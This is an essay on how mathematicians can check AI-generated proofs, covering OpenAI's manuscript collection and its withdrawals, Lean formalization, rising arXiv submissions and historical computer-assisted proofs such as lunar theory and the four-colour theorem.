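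*OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a guide on lance.fortnow.com to 188 of the collection's papers, quotes OpenAI's warning that "some of the unformalized results could have issues". According to Constantin, one mathematician who had worked on the Navier–Stokes problem doubted that anyone had properly checked all the results.

Statements about how much of the collection Lean has checked use different denominators:

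- The Xena Project found that about 45% of the papers came with Lean code, which is roughly 325 of the 722.
- Its figure for code that doesn't state the paper's main theorem, 38 out of 290 or about 13%, is a share of the theorems that came with code.
- The guide marks a whole family as formalized if the repository contains a formalization for it. A family has about two papers on average, so the mark doesn't guarantee that Lean has checked both.

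The number of problems attempted also affects how many false proofs pass review. Suppose the model couldn't solve 3,600 of the 4,000 problems, but for 1% of those it wrote a wrong proof that passed OpenAI's checks. The collection would then contain 36 false solutions, about a tenth of the 372 families. Nobody outside OpenAI knows the real rate or can rerun the model. The Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence, an independent panel that advised OpenAI, had asked AI companies in September to stop testing hard problems on private models and to publish the prompts, time and computing cost behind each result.

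### Three withdrawals in a day

OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts on 7 October. One of them concerns whether Weil classes on abelian eightfolds (certain eight-dimensional geometric spaces) come from shapes defined by polynomial equations. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two used.

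According to OpenAI's change log, the first manuscript took a sign to be +1 when its own convention made it −1. The argument relied on a theorem that assumes a certain count is zero. With the right sign, the count wasn't zero, so the theorem didn't apply. In a made-up example, if the count is 4 − 4s, where s is the sign, it is 0 for s = +1 and 8 for s = −1.

The three papers almost certainly did not have complete Lean proofs of their main theorems. Lean would have rejected a proof that applied a theorem without meeting its conditions. If Lean had accepted a different proof, OpenAI could have corrected the text instead of withdrawing the papers.

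Withdrawing a proof doesn't refute the statement. Cancelling the sixes in 16/64 gives the correct answer, 1/4, by an invalid method. The claims about Weil classes may likewise be true, but these papers no longer support them.

OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts, repairing proofs, correcting statements and clarifying hypotheses. Including the withdrawals, that makes 17 papers, or 2.4% of the collection, and it counts only the problems found almost immediately. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, told Retraction Watch that he wasn't surprised an error had spread to three papers and that he suspected more errors would turn up.

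OpenAI handled the error well in one respect. All three papers were in the same repository, so it could trace which ones depended on the faulty argument, and it keeps every earlier version public. In the ordinary literature, a correction appears in one journal, while the papers that used the result may be spread across many others, and their authors may never hear of it.

Outsiders have also had trouble reading the manuscripts. In *oai-math-revised*, a guest post on Terence Tao's blog, Nellore, Schmitt and colleagues (2026) describe them as sometimes hard to understand and incomplete in their citations. They set up a public project to rewrite the manuscripts and invited everyone from students to professors to join. Rewriting should make errors easier to find, since a volunteer who has to explain a step is more likely to notice that it doesn't follow. But the project depends on experts willing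 to review hundreds of papers they didn't write.

### An error in the checking

Reviewers can make mistakes too. At the start of August, OpenAI released proofs for ten problems that, according to the company, had seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade. Willison (2026) notes in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* that OpenAI spent less than $2,000 on each problem and supplied Lean formalizations, but didn't reveal how many other problems it had spent similar amounts on without solving them.

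One of the ten is about games in which a referee sends a question to each of two players. The players share entangled particles but can't communicate. OpenAI's model proved that if their best chance of winning one game is below 100%, then, as expected, their chance of winning n copies played at once shrinks exponentially as n grows.

An early outside audit reported what looked like a reversed condition in the proof. *A Human Audit of OpenAIs AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (2026) explains why the auditors withdrew this criticism. The proof builds up a set D of games one at a time. In words, the condition is

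average chance of losing a game outside D, given that the players win every game in D > δ

If the average chance of losing a game outside D is above δ, at least one of those games has a chance of losing above δ. Adding that game to D multiplies the chance of winning every game in D by less than 1 − δ. Repeating the step shrinks that chance exponentially.

In the manuscript, a bar over a symbol meant "lose" instead of "win". A program that extracted the text from the PDF dropped the bar, so the auditors saw a condition on the average chance of winning. That condition is useless because players who win every game satisfy it for any δ below 1, yet their chance of winning never shrinks. The auditors' objection was reasonable, but it applied to a formula that wasn't in the paper.

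This mistake could recur when a model reviews a PDF, since the model may receive the same damaged text. Several models reading one bad extraction could all report the same nonexistent error. Before acting on an objection, a researcher should compare the formula with the typeset page.

The current record, which covers 18 documents on individual chapters, contains no confirmed error in a main result, but this doesn't show that all the proofs are right. In another chapter, a reviewer couldn't consider some of the analysis fully checked.

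### How the risk accumulates

Most theorems rely on many earlier results. Suppose a proof needs 20 lemmas, each with an independent 2% chance of being wrong. The chance that all 20 are right is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%, so the proof has about a 33% chance of failing, even though a referee might have good reason to accept each lemma.

The chance of failure depends heavily on where researchers put extra checks. The table's figures are based on the assumptions that a Lean check removes all risk from a lemma and that second proofs have the same error rate as the first.

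| Support for the theorem | Chance that no valid proof remains |
|---|---|
| One proof with 20 lemmas | 33% |
| The same proof, with 10 of the lemmas checked in Lean | 18% |
| Two proofs with 20 lemmas each, five of them shared | 16% |
| Two proofs with no lemmas in common | 11% |
| One proof, with two independent proofs of every lemma | 0.8% |

The last row has the same number of lemma proofs as the row above it, but the theorem is far safer. Two separate proofs of the theorem both fail if each contains one bad lemma, whereas if every lemma is proved twice, the theorem's proof fails only when both proofs of the same lemma are wrong. So it makes sense to check lemmas as they are written rather than after the theorem is finished.

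These figures are too optimistic if the errors are correlated, as they may be when one model writes everything, but too pessimistic in that many errors are easy to repair. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026) reports one such error in the theory of entangled games. The published theorem required k ≥ md, where k, m and d are parameters of a test, but a later stage of the proof needs k ≥ 400md. Formalizing the proof in Lean exposed the gap. The conclusion holds under the stronger condition, so the theorem needed only a small correction. But a later paper that used k = 10md would have satisfied the printed condition while relying on a case that the proof didn't cover.

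OpenAI's theorem about repeated games shows how a second route can help. It spread quickly: MathWorld, an online reference work, already describes the AI-generated proof as having established the result. If the players' best chance of winning one game is 1 − ε, the chance of winning n copies is at most

exp(−c ε¹³ n / (ε + ln(|A||B|)))

Here |A| and |B| are the numbers of possible answers, and c is a positive constant. *Parallel Repetition for Entangled Games with Gap Exponent Three* (Zhao Song, 2026) replaced the exponent 13 with 3. For ε = 0.1, that changes the factor from 10⁻¹³ to 10⁻³, which is a large improvement unless the constants differ by as much.

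Song's proof improves one part of OpenAI's argument, so the two may share weaknesses. *Exponential parallel repetition for entangled games*, a paper on Anthropic's website, differs more from OpenAI's argument. It converts any strategy into strategies for a modified "anchored" game, then uses a theorem from complex analysis to transfer the bound to the original game. Its result doesn't specify how the constants depend on the game, so it couldn't replace OpenAI's formula. But it would still support exponential decay if OpenAI's proof turned out to be wrong, so a paper that needs only the decay is safer than one that needs the exponent.

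### More papers for the same checkers

A second route takes an expert's time, and experts have more papers to read. arXiv received 20,569 submissions in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. Nee and colleagues point out that if researchers produce k times as many papers and the number of reviewers stays the same, the time available for each paper falls to about 1/k of what it was. By that rule, a paper from September 2026 would get about half as much review time as one from two years earlier.

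The term "credibility debt" refers to the work that an author passes on to readers by leaving a result unchecked. An author may save a few minutes by not testing a formula, but each careful reader then spends hours checking it. The debt grows when later papers use the formula.

Mathematics has grown especially fast. Nee and colleagues counted 47,127 entries in arXiv's mathematics lists from January to August 2026, 33.5% more than in the same months of 2025. They estimated the expected number using a synthetic control, a weighted mixture of other fields chosen because it had closely tracked mathematics until the end of 2025. It predicted 42,113 entries for the same eight months of 2026, so the actual count was 11.9% higher. Other reasonable versions of the method gave 9.6% to 14.9%.

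The 11.9% is not the share of papers due to AI. Physicists and computer scientists use AI too, so the mixture already includes some of its effect, which would make the figure too low. But a popular new topic, or authors hurrying to submit before stricter rules, could have raised it. Mathematics showed the largest jump of the 15 fields that fitted the method well enough, but this is modest statistical evidence because one field would rank first even by chance. The growth covered 29 of 30 branches of mathematics, so a single fashionable topic can't explain it.

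The small group of authors with at least ten submissions in eight months grew from 107 to 289, and one had 44. More papers doesn't necessarily mean worse ones, but Nee and colleagues cite an analysis of 2.1 million preprints in which authors who appeared to have adopted AI produced 24–89% more papers, while several indirect measures of quality fell.

### arXiv's cap

In the autumn, arXiv limited each person to two submissions a month. Jones (2026) reports in *How can research platforms deal with the ‘slop’ deluge?* that the decision has intensified a debate about how to protect the literature from low-quality AI output.

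The cap is simple and doesn't require anyone to guess whether a model wrote a paper. It would stop someone from posting dozens of unchecked manuscripts. But it probably can't reduce the total much, because most authors never come near it. Two submissions a month would allow 16 in eight months, and only 0.49% of mathematics authors had ten or more. The busiest 1% accounted for 6.5% of authorships in 2026. Even if arXiv had barred them, the drop would have been small compared with the rise of about a third in submissions.

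A cap also treats a mathematician with three carefully checked short papers the same as one with three unchecked papers. It gives authors a reason to combine several results in one long manuscript, which is harder to review. Nee and colleagues, who wrote before arXiv announced the cap, recommended that any rate limit make room for large collaborations and linked sets of results. arXiv had tightened its rules on endorsement, in which an established author vouches for a newcomer, around the start of 2026. They also warned that this can keep out independent researchers and people at poorly connected institutions.

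Companies can avoid arXiv's limit by publishing elsewhere. OpenAI's 722 manuscripts were on GitHub, and mathematicians still had to decide which ones to believe.

### Why faster tools can lead to less checking

Duede and colleagues argue that researchers often won't use the time they save with AI for checking. In their economic model, a scientist first spends time finding out how valuable a project could be. If the project looks good enough, she does the work required for publication, such as figures and formatting. She can then spend more time improving the paper, for instance by ruling out counterexamples, or leave it as it is and start another project.

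She stops improving a paper when another hour on it would be worth less than an hour on something new. If v is the project's greatest possible value, u(t) the share of it that she obtains after t hours, and λ the value of an hour spent elsewhere, she stops when

v u′(t) = λ

If a project has value v = 1, and b hours beyond the required work give a researcher a share 1 − e⁻ᵇ of that value, then another hour is worth about e⁻ᵇ. If an hour of her time is worth λ = 0.1, she stops after 2.3 more hours with 90% of the value. If AI doubles the value of her time to λ = 0.2, she stops after 1.6 hours with 80%, so she finishes more papers but each is less complete.

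AI's effect on papers depends on which part of the work it speeds up. If it makes promising projects quicker to find, scientists become choosier and develop each paper less. If it shortens the required work, they publish more of their projects but again develop each one less. Papers become more thorough only when AI speeds up the work of improving them. This suggests that a tool that checks derivations quickly and reliably could improve the literature, while one that only writes papers faster could make it worse.

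This effect is a theoretical prediction. It assumes that AI makes no additional mistakes, so any errors that models introduce would add to the effect. It also assumes that journals and employers keep rewarding the same things. If a journal required an independent check of every central equation, authors couldn't skip checking to start another paper.

### Five experts for one proof

Important results can still get careful scrutiny. On 26 October OpenAI released its computer-checked proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory exists in four dimensions, which is half of a Millennium Prize problem. Five outside experts, including Michael Douglas, examined the proof as a committee and accepted it in November. The other half, the mass gap, was still open in late November.

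The committee could work this quickly because Lean had already checked the individual steps, so its members could concentrate on the definitions and the theorem's statement. That is a good use of experts, but few results will get this many. A committee of five for each of the 372 families in OpenAI's October collection would require filling 1,860 places, mostly with specialists who have their own papers to write and others to review.

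The committee also complained that OpenAI hadn't properly credited the earlier human work the proof relies on. Failing to credit work properly is unfair to the people who did it and makes errors harder to trace. When someone finds a mistake in an old paper, others follow citations to find the affected results, so they will miss a proof that uses the paper without citing it.

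## What can be known when no person has followed the algebra

Because there are so few experts, some results will rest on derivations that nobody has followed. Astronomers and mathematicians have relied on machine-made algebra for more than half a century, so there is some history of how it fails and why people believed it anyway.

### A lunar theory, by hand and by computer

The French astronomer Charles Delaunay spent 20 years deriving formulas for the Moon's motion under the pull of the Earth and the Sun. They filled 1,800 pages in two volumes, published in 1860 and 1867, according to Olley's *A task that exceeded the technology*. Around 1970, three scientists at Boeing redid the algebra by computer. To check their program, they compared its output with Delaunay's formulas term by term.

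*Analytical Lunar Ephemeris* (Deprit, Henrard and Rom, 1971) lists 101 corrections to Delaunay: 49 in the Moon's longitude, 45 in its latitude, and seven in the rates at which its orbit slowly turns. In one term, Delaunay had 23 where the computer found 33. A single faulty addition earlier in the work may explain several of the errors in the turning rates. The mathematician Ernest Brown had found two of these errors by hand in 1897 but corrected only one properly. In the other, he changed Delaunay's 73,423 to 73,413, while the computer gave 72,873.

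The comparison also supported the program, since 422 of the 460 periodic terms in Delaunay's longitude needed no correction. A person working by hand and a computer program tend to make different mistakes, so this much agreement is strong evidence for both. Davenport (2012) says in *Computer Algebra or Computer Mathematics?* that the computation now takes under a second.

Brown then spent 14 years developing his own lunar theory, which became the standard for national almanacs. Olley writes that nobody tried to check it by reproducing the derivation, partly because the origin of some of its numbers was unclear. In the 1930s, Brown and the astronomer Wallace Eckert instead put the finished formulas into Newton's equations of motion and used punched-card machines to calculate what was left over, which would be zero for an exact solution. Before Brown died in 1938, Eckert could tell him that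 the theory basically satisfied the equations. This gave astronomers good reason to trust formulas whose derivation they had never followed.

### The four-colour theorem

The four-colour theorem states that four colours are enough to colour any map so that regions with a common border differ. Alfred Kempe published a proof in 1879 that was short enough for any mathematician to read, but nobody found the mistake in it for 11 years.

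Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem in 1976. They supposed that some maps need five colours and considered the smallest one. They listed arrangements of regions and showed that this map must contain at least one of them. They then showed that each arrangement is reducible, meaning that a map containing it can be shrunk to a smaller map, and that a four-colouring of the smaller map leads to one of the original. The smallest map that needs five colours would then need only four, which is a contradiction.

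The list had 1,834 arrangements (Cook, *A 50-year-old computer-assisted proof*, 2026), and a program had to check each of them, which took more than 1,000 hours of computer time (Scientific American, *How a Doodler's Problem Sparked a Controversy in Math*). *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) quotes Appel and Haken's description of what a reader faced: 50 pages of text and diagrams, 85 more pages with almost 2,500 diagrams, and 400 pages on microfiche. Reading all of it still wouldn't have checked the computer's work.

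Appel recalled that at an early talk, people over 40 couldn't believe a proof by computer, while people under 40 couldn't believe one with 700 pages of hand calculations. Secco and Pereira (2017) tell this story in *Proofs Versus Experiments* and also describe an error in the proof that a student, Ulrich Schmidt, found in the 1980s. Appel and Haken concluded that the error didn't affect the result.

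### Is a computer proof an experiment?

In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that the computer-assisted proof of the four-colour theorem had changed what mathematicians mean by a proof. He thought that a traditional proof convinces people, can be formalized, and is surveyable, meaning that a person can read and check it. The four-colour proof isn't surveyable, because nobody could verify all its calculations in a lifetime. Mathematicians believe the result because they trust the computer, and that trust depends on facts about hardware and software that they know only from experience. Tymoczko concluded that this was the first theorem people knew from something like an experiment.

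Tymoczko also imagined a community of Martian mathematicians with a genius named Simon, as *The Informal Logic of Mathematical Proof* describes. Simon proves many important theorems but states others without proof, and his reputation is so high that the Martians come to accept "Simon says" as a proof. Tymoczko saw no formal difference between appealing to Simon and appealing to a computer.

Philosophers replied in several ways:

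- Paul Teller thought that Tymoczko had confused a proof with the checking of a proof. If a good mathematician writes a proof that Teller can't follow, it is still a proof in the ordinary sense, and the same is true of a computer's.
- Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker accepted that the proof depends partly on experience but denied that this was new. Anyone who does a long calculation by hand also relies on eyesight and memory.
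- Swart (1980) argued that all mathematical truths are independent of experience, however people arrive at them, but proposed a new status between conjecture and theorem.
- Dag Prawitz agreed with Tymoczko that people know the theorem only through experience. But he added that a computer's report that it has found a proof can be more trustworthy than a person's.

Prawitz's answer seems the most useful because it separates the kind of evidence from its strength. Kempe's proof was wrong even though a person could survey all of its reasoning.

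Secco and Pereira also borrow a distinction that Tymoczko blurred, between local and global surveyability. A proof is locally surveyable if someone can check each step, and globally surveyable if someone can grasp why the steps together prove the theorem. Someone can do either without the other. Appel and Haken understood why their 1,834 cases were enough but couldn't check the calculations themselves, while a student can sometimes check every line of a proof without seeing why it works.

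The mathematician Oscar Lanford, quoted in *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan*, wanted users of a program to prove it correct and to understand how the computer rounds numbers and how its operating system works. Hardly anyone could do this today. Having a separate program check the output is more practical. In 2016 Heule, Kullmann and Marek proved that however the whole numbers are divided into two groups, at least one group contains three numbers with a² + b² = c². Nobody has read their proof, which takes up almost 200 terabytes, but a checking program has verified it.

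### When algebra software is wrong

Software can also fail at much more ordinary work. In *The Misfortunes of a Trio of Mathematicians Using Computer Algebra Systems*, Durán, Pérez and Varona (2014) were looking for counterexamples to their own conjectures about determinants, which are numbers calculated from square grids of numbers. They used only whole numbers, so rounding couldn't cause errors. Mathematica produced some counterexamples, but one of the three was using Maple, which gave different results. Mathematica then produced false counterexamples to a theorem proved in 1961.

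In one test, the correct determinant was about 2 × 10⁹⁷⁶². Mathematica gave about −3 × 10⁹⁷⁶⁸, which has the wrong sign and is over a million times too large in magnitude, and on another run it gave −8 × 10⁹⁷⁶⁸. Durán and colleagues reported the problem in October 2013. Lichtblau (2014), a Mathematica developer, explained on the company's forum that the first example came from a typo in the code. Fixing the typo left a deeper bug, which the developers learned about in August 2014 and fixed in version 10.0.2. Older versions used a slower method without this problem.

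Durán and colleagues advise researchers to use at least two algebra systems when they can't easily verify an answer otherwise. That would have helped here, but their own article contains a case where it fails. They asked for the average of

|e^(2πix) + e^(2πiy)|

as x and y each range from 0 to 1. Mathematica and Maple both gave zero. This can't be right, because the expression is never negative and is almost always positive. The correct answer is 4/π, or about 1.27. Even programs from rival companies can have correlated errors, and here a glance at the signs was a better check than a second program.

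### What carries over to language models

An algebra system follows fixed rules, so its errors have causes that a developer can find and repair for every user. This was true even of the determinant bug, where the answers varied from run to run. Users of open-source software can look for the cause themselves. Demeyer, Stein and Whitcher, who use and help to develop SageMath, make this point in its favour in *Beyond the Black Box* (2016). When a language model drops a minus sign, nobody can trace the error to a line of code. Researchers can usually know no more about a model's reliability than its error rate on similar problems, and for an unfamiliar research problem there may be no such rate.

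Language models, however, have the advantage of being able to write out their steps. Nobody could have read the four-colour calculations, but a physicist can read a four-page derivation by Claude as she would read one in a textbook. If she follows every step and finds it valid, she doesn't have to trust Claude. Tymoczko's story about Simon applies only if she accepts the answer without following the steps. For most derivations in ordinary papers, the algebra is short enough for a person to follow, but people don't always do so.

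Running a model several times may not give independent proofs. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) describes an experiment in which language models proved all 465 propositions in Euclid's *Elements*, using only what Euclid's system allows. Judged by the earlier results they cited, the AI proofs were nearly twice as similar to one another as they were to human proofs, and this pattern held across runs and models. A new proof by a person may therefore add more evidence than another run.

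### Four reasons to believe a result, and the deletion channel

A reader may believe a result because she has followed the proof, she trusts an author who has, a reliable process produced it, or a proof assistant has checked it. Papailiopoulos's deletion-channel bounds are a good test of all four reasons because he says he didn't fully understand the proof himself.

The channel deletes each bit with probability d. If it removes the second and fifth bits of 101100, the receiver gets only 1110. The capacity C(d) is the highest rate, in bits of information per transmitted bit, at which a sender can communicate with an error probability that shrinks towards zero as messages get longer. Nobody has found an exact formula for it in nearly six decades.

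*Binary Deletion Channel Capacity to Within One Hundredth of a Bit* (Papailiopoulos, 2026) gives lower and upper bounds on the channel's capacity for every d. If the proof is right, their midpoint is within 0.0095 bits of the capacity. The table compares these bounds with the best earlier ones that the paper lists, and with an upper bound by Soysal, which Tian and Narayanan describe as fully formalized in Lean.

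| Deletion probability d | Earlier bounds | Papailiopoulos's bounds | Soysal's upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1103 to 0.1896 | 0.1145 to 0.1302 | Doesn't apply |
| 0.7 | 0.0477 to 0.1074 | 0.0512 to 0.0666 | 0.0750 |
| 0.9 | 0.0123 to 0.0358 | 0.0129 to 0.0222 | 0.0250 |

A reader could try to follow the proof. The paper is over 100 pages long, but some steps are easy. For example, the agents computed bounds only at certain values of d and had to cover the values in between. They used the known fact that C(d)/(1 − d) never increases as d grows. If the capacity is at most u at some smaller value a, and at least ℓ at some larger value b, then

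(1 − d) × ℓ/(1 − b) ≤ C(d) ≤ (1 − d) × u/(1 − a)

With the table's bounds for 0.5 and 0.7, this puts C(0.6) between 0.068 and 0.105. The paper gets much tighter bounds by dividing the range into 4,931 small intervals. The hard part is showing that a finite list of inequalities covers every possible input, even though a few received bits may come from arbitrarily far away in the message. A specialist who worked through that part would have excellent reason to believe the result.

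Readers of this proof can't rely on an author having followed it. Papailiopoulos posed the question, steered the research and directed the presentation. The agents developed the arguments, designed and ran the numerical checks, reviewed the proofs and wrote the manuscript. The project began on 25 August, and the numerical certificate was complete by 10 September. His openness about this is a good reason to trust his account of the project, but not the theorem itself.

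The process is reliable only for the inequalities, which anyone can recheck by rerunning the programs. The argument that connects them to the capacity depends mainly on the agents' audits of one another, and nobody knows how often agents accept a wrong proof in such audits. In the four-colour proof, by contrast, people understood why the cases were enough and left the cases to the computer. Readers can also quickly check that no upper bound in the table is below a lower bound, since one of the two would then be wrong. The new bounds pass this check, which rules out a gross error, but an upper bound that was slightly too low would also pass.

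No proof assistant has checked this proof, but Soysal's theorem supports a weaker claim, that C(d) is at most (1 − d)/4 for 0.65 ≤ d < 1. For d = 0.7 this gives 0.075, far better than the earlier 0.1074. Someone who needs a dependable upper limit should use 0.075, provided that the formal statement matches the one in the paper. An engineer estimating roughly how far a new code is from the limit can reasonably use Papailiopoulos's numbers for now, but a mathematician shouldn't build another theorem on them until someone has checked the argument.

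### Knowing that and knowing why

If a specialist confirmed Papailiopoulos's whole proof, readers would know the capacity to within a hundredth of a bit, but they might still not know why it has that value. The paper also doesn't supply practical codes that reach the rates it proves possible. Tian and Narayanan point out that engineers often get more from the constructions and design principles behind a theorem than from its statement. Formal verification doesn't provide those constructions or principles either.

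The four-colour theorem has been in this position for 50 years. Others have simplified and formalized the proof. Cook writes that everyone accepts the theorem, but that no proof lets a person see why four colours are enough. *Mathematics in the age of the reproduction of intelligence* (2026) discusses the philosopher Yehuda Rav's view that a proof contains much more knowledge than the theorem it establishes. This would explain why mathematicians look for new proofs of theorems they already know to be true. According to the paper, people may learn new methods from AI-generated proofs, but many of these proofs will probably be both correct and esoteric.

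Lunar theory shows the difference. Since 1984, American and British almanacs have relied on numerical integration, which calculates the Moon's motion in small steps. This method gives very accurate positions for the years it covers, but it doesn't easily show the periods of the Moon's motion, which astronomers can read directly from a formula. Some researchers also argue that formulas can do better over the long spans needed to study ancient observations.

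The psychologist Molly Crockett and the anthropologist Lisa Messeri warned in Nature in 2024 that AI tools can create illusions of understanding, in which scientists believe they understand more than they do. They feared that scientists would produce more but understand less. A fluent derivation is likely to create this illusion, because agreeing with each line feels much like understanding it. Similarly, Tian and Narayanan argue that if a model wrote a paper's clear explanation, the clarity doesn't show how well the authors understand the argument. They were influenced by a 2026 article in which Terence Tao considers what would happen to the goals and values of mathematics if AI systems could do research-level work. A checked proof that nobody understood would be enough if the only goal were a list of true theorems, but it is only a start if mathematicians also want ideas they can use and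 teach.

People or models can explain a result after it has been proved, and this already happens. Tian and Narayanan describe a paper by Pichler on three conjectures about noisy channels, where the Lean formalization came first and the version for human readers, largely drafted by AI, came afterwards. Volunteers are rewriting OpenAI's manuscripts, and Badea has explained Claude's invariant subspace construction. Such explanations are more likely for famous results, which attract people who want to explain them, than for a routine lemma in an appendix. Waiting can also make the job harder. After Brown's death, nobody could be sure where some of the numbers in his lunar theory had come from.

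### Whether researchers lose the ability to check

If the explanation comes later, someone must still be able to judge whether it is right. Researchers who leave their derivations to AI assistants may lose that ability, and students may never acquire it. The evidence for this is weak because it comes from other kinds of work.

In *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* (2024), Bastani and colleagues gave Turkish high-school students access to GPT-4 while they practised mathematics. Students with an ordinary chat interface solved 48% more practice problems than students without AI, but then scored 17% lower than them on an exam taken without AI. A version that gave hints designed by teachers improved practice results even more and largely avoided the harm. This large randomized experiment is good evidence about beginners, but a physicist who has done algebra for 20 years may have much less to lose.

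Experienced professionals may lose skills too. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors at four Polish centres who had begun using AI to detect growths during colonoscopies. In procedures without AI, the share of patients in whom they found at least one growth fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study wasn't randomized, so something else may have caused the drop. Spotting a growth on a screen is also very different from spotting a wrong sign in a derivation.

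The history of lunar theory offers mixed evidence. Eckert's programmers Harry Smith and Sarah Bellesheim had no training in astronomy and learned what they needed on the job. But the rule for choosing which terms to calculate in Eckert's last project left out some significant ones. Martin Gutzwiller, who supervised the project after Eckert's death, discovered the omission only by comparing the results with newer solutions.

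Schwartz could find Claude's errors because he had chosen a calculation he could do himself, and Taylor could check formal statements because he already knew the theorems they were meant to express. Both had learned these skills by doing mathematics without an assistant. Nobody yet knows whether a student can learn them just by checking a model's derivations. Until there is better evidence, it seems sensible for students to derive at least a simple case by hand before they ask a model for the general one. This would give them some practice and an answer to test the model's against.
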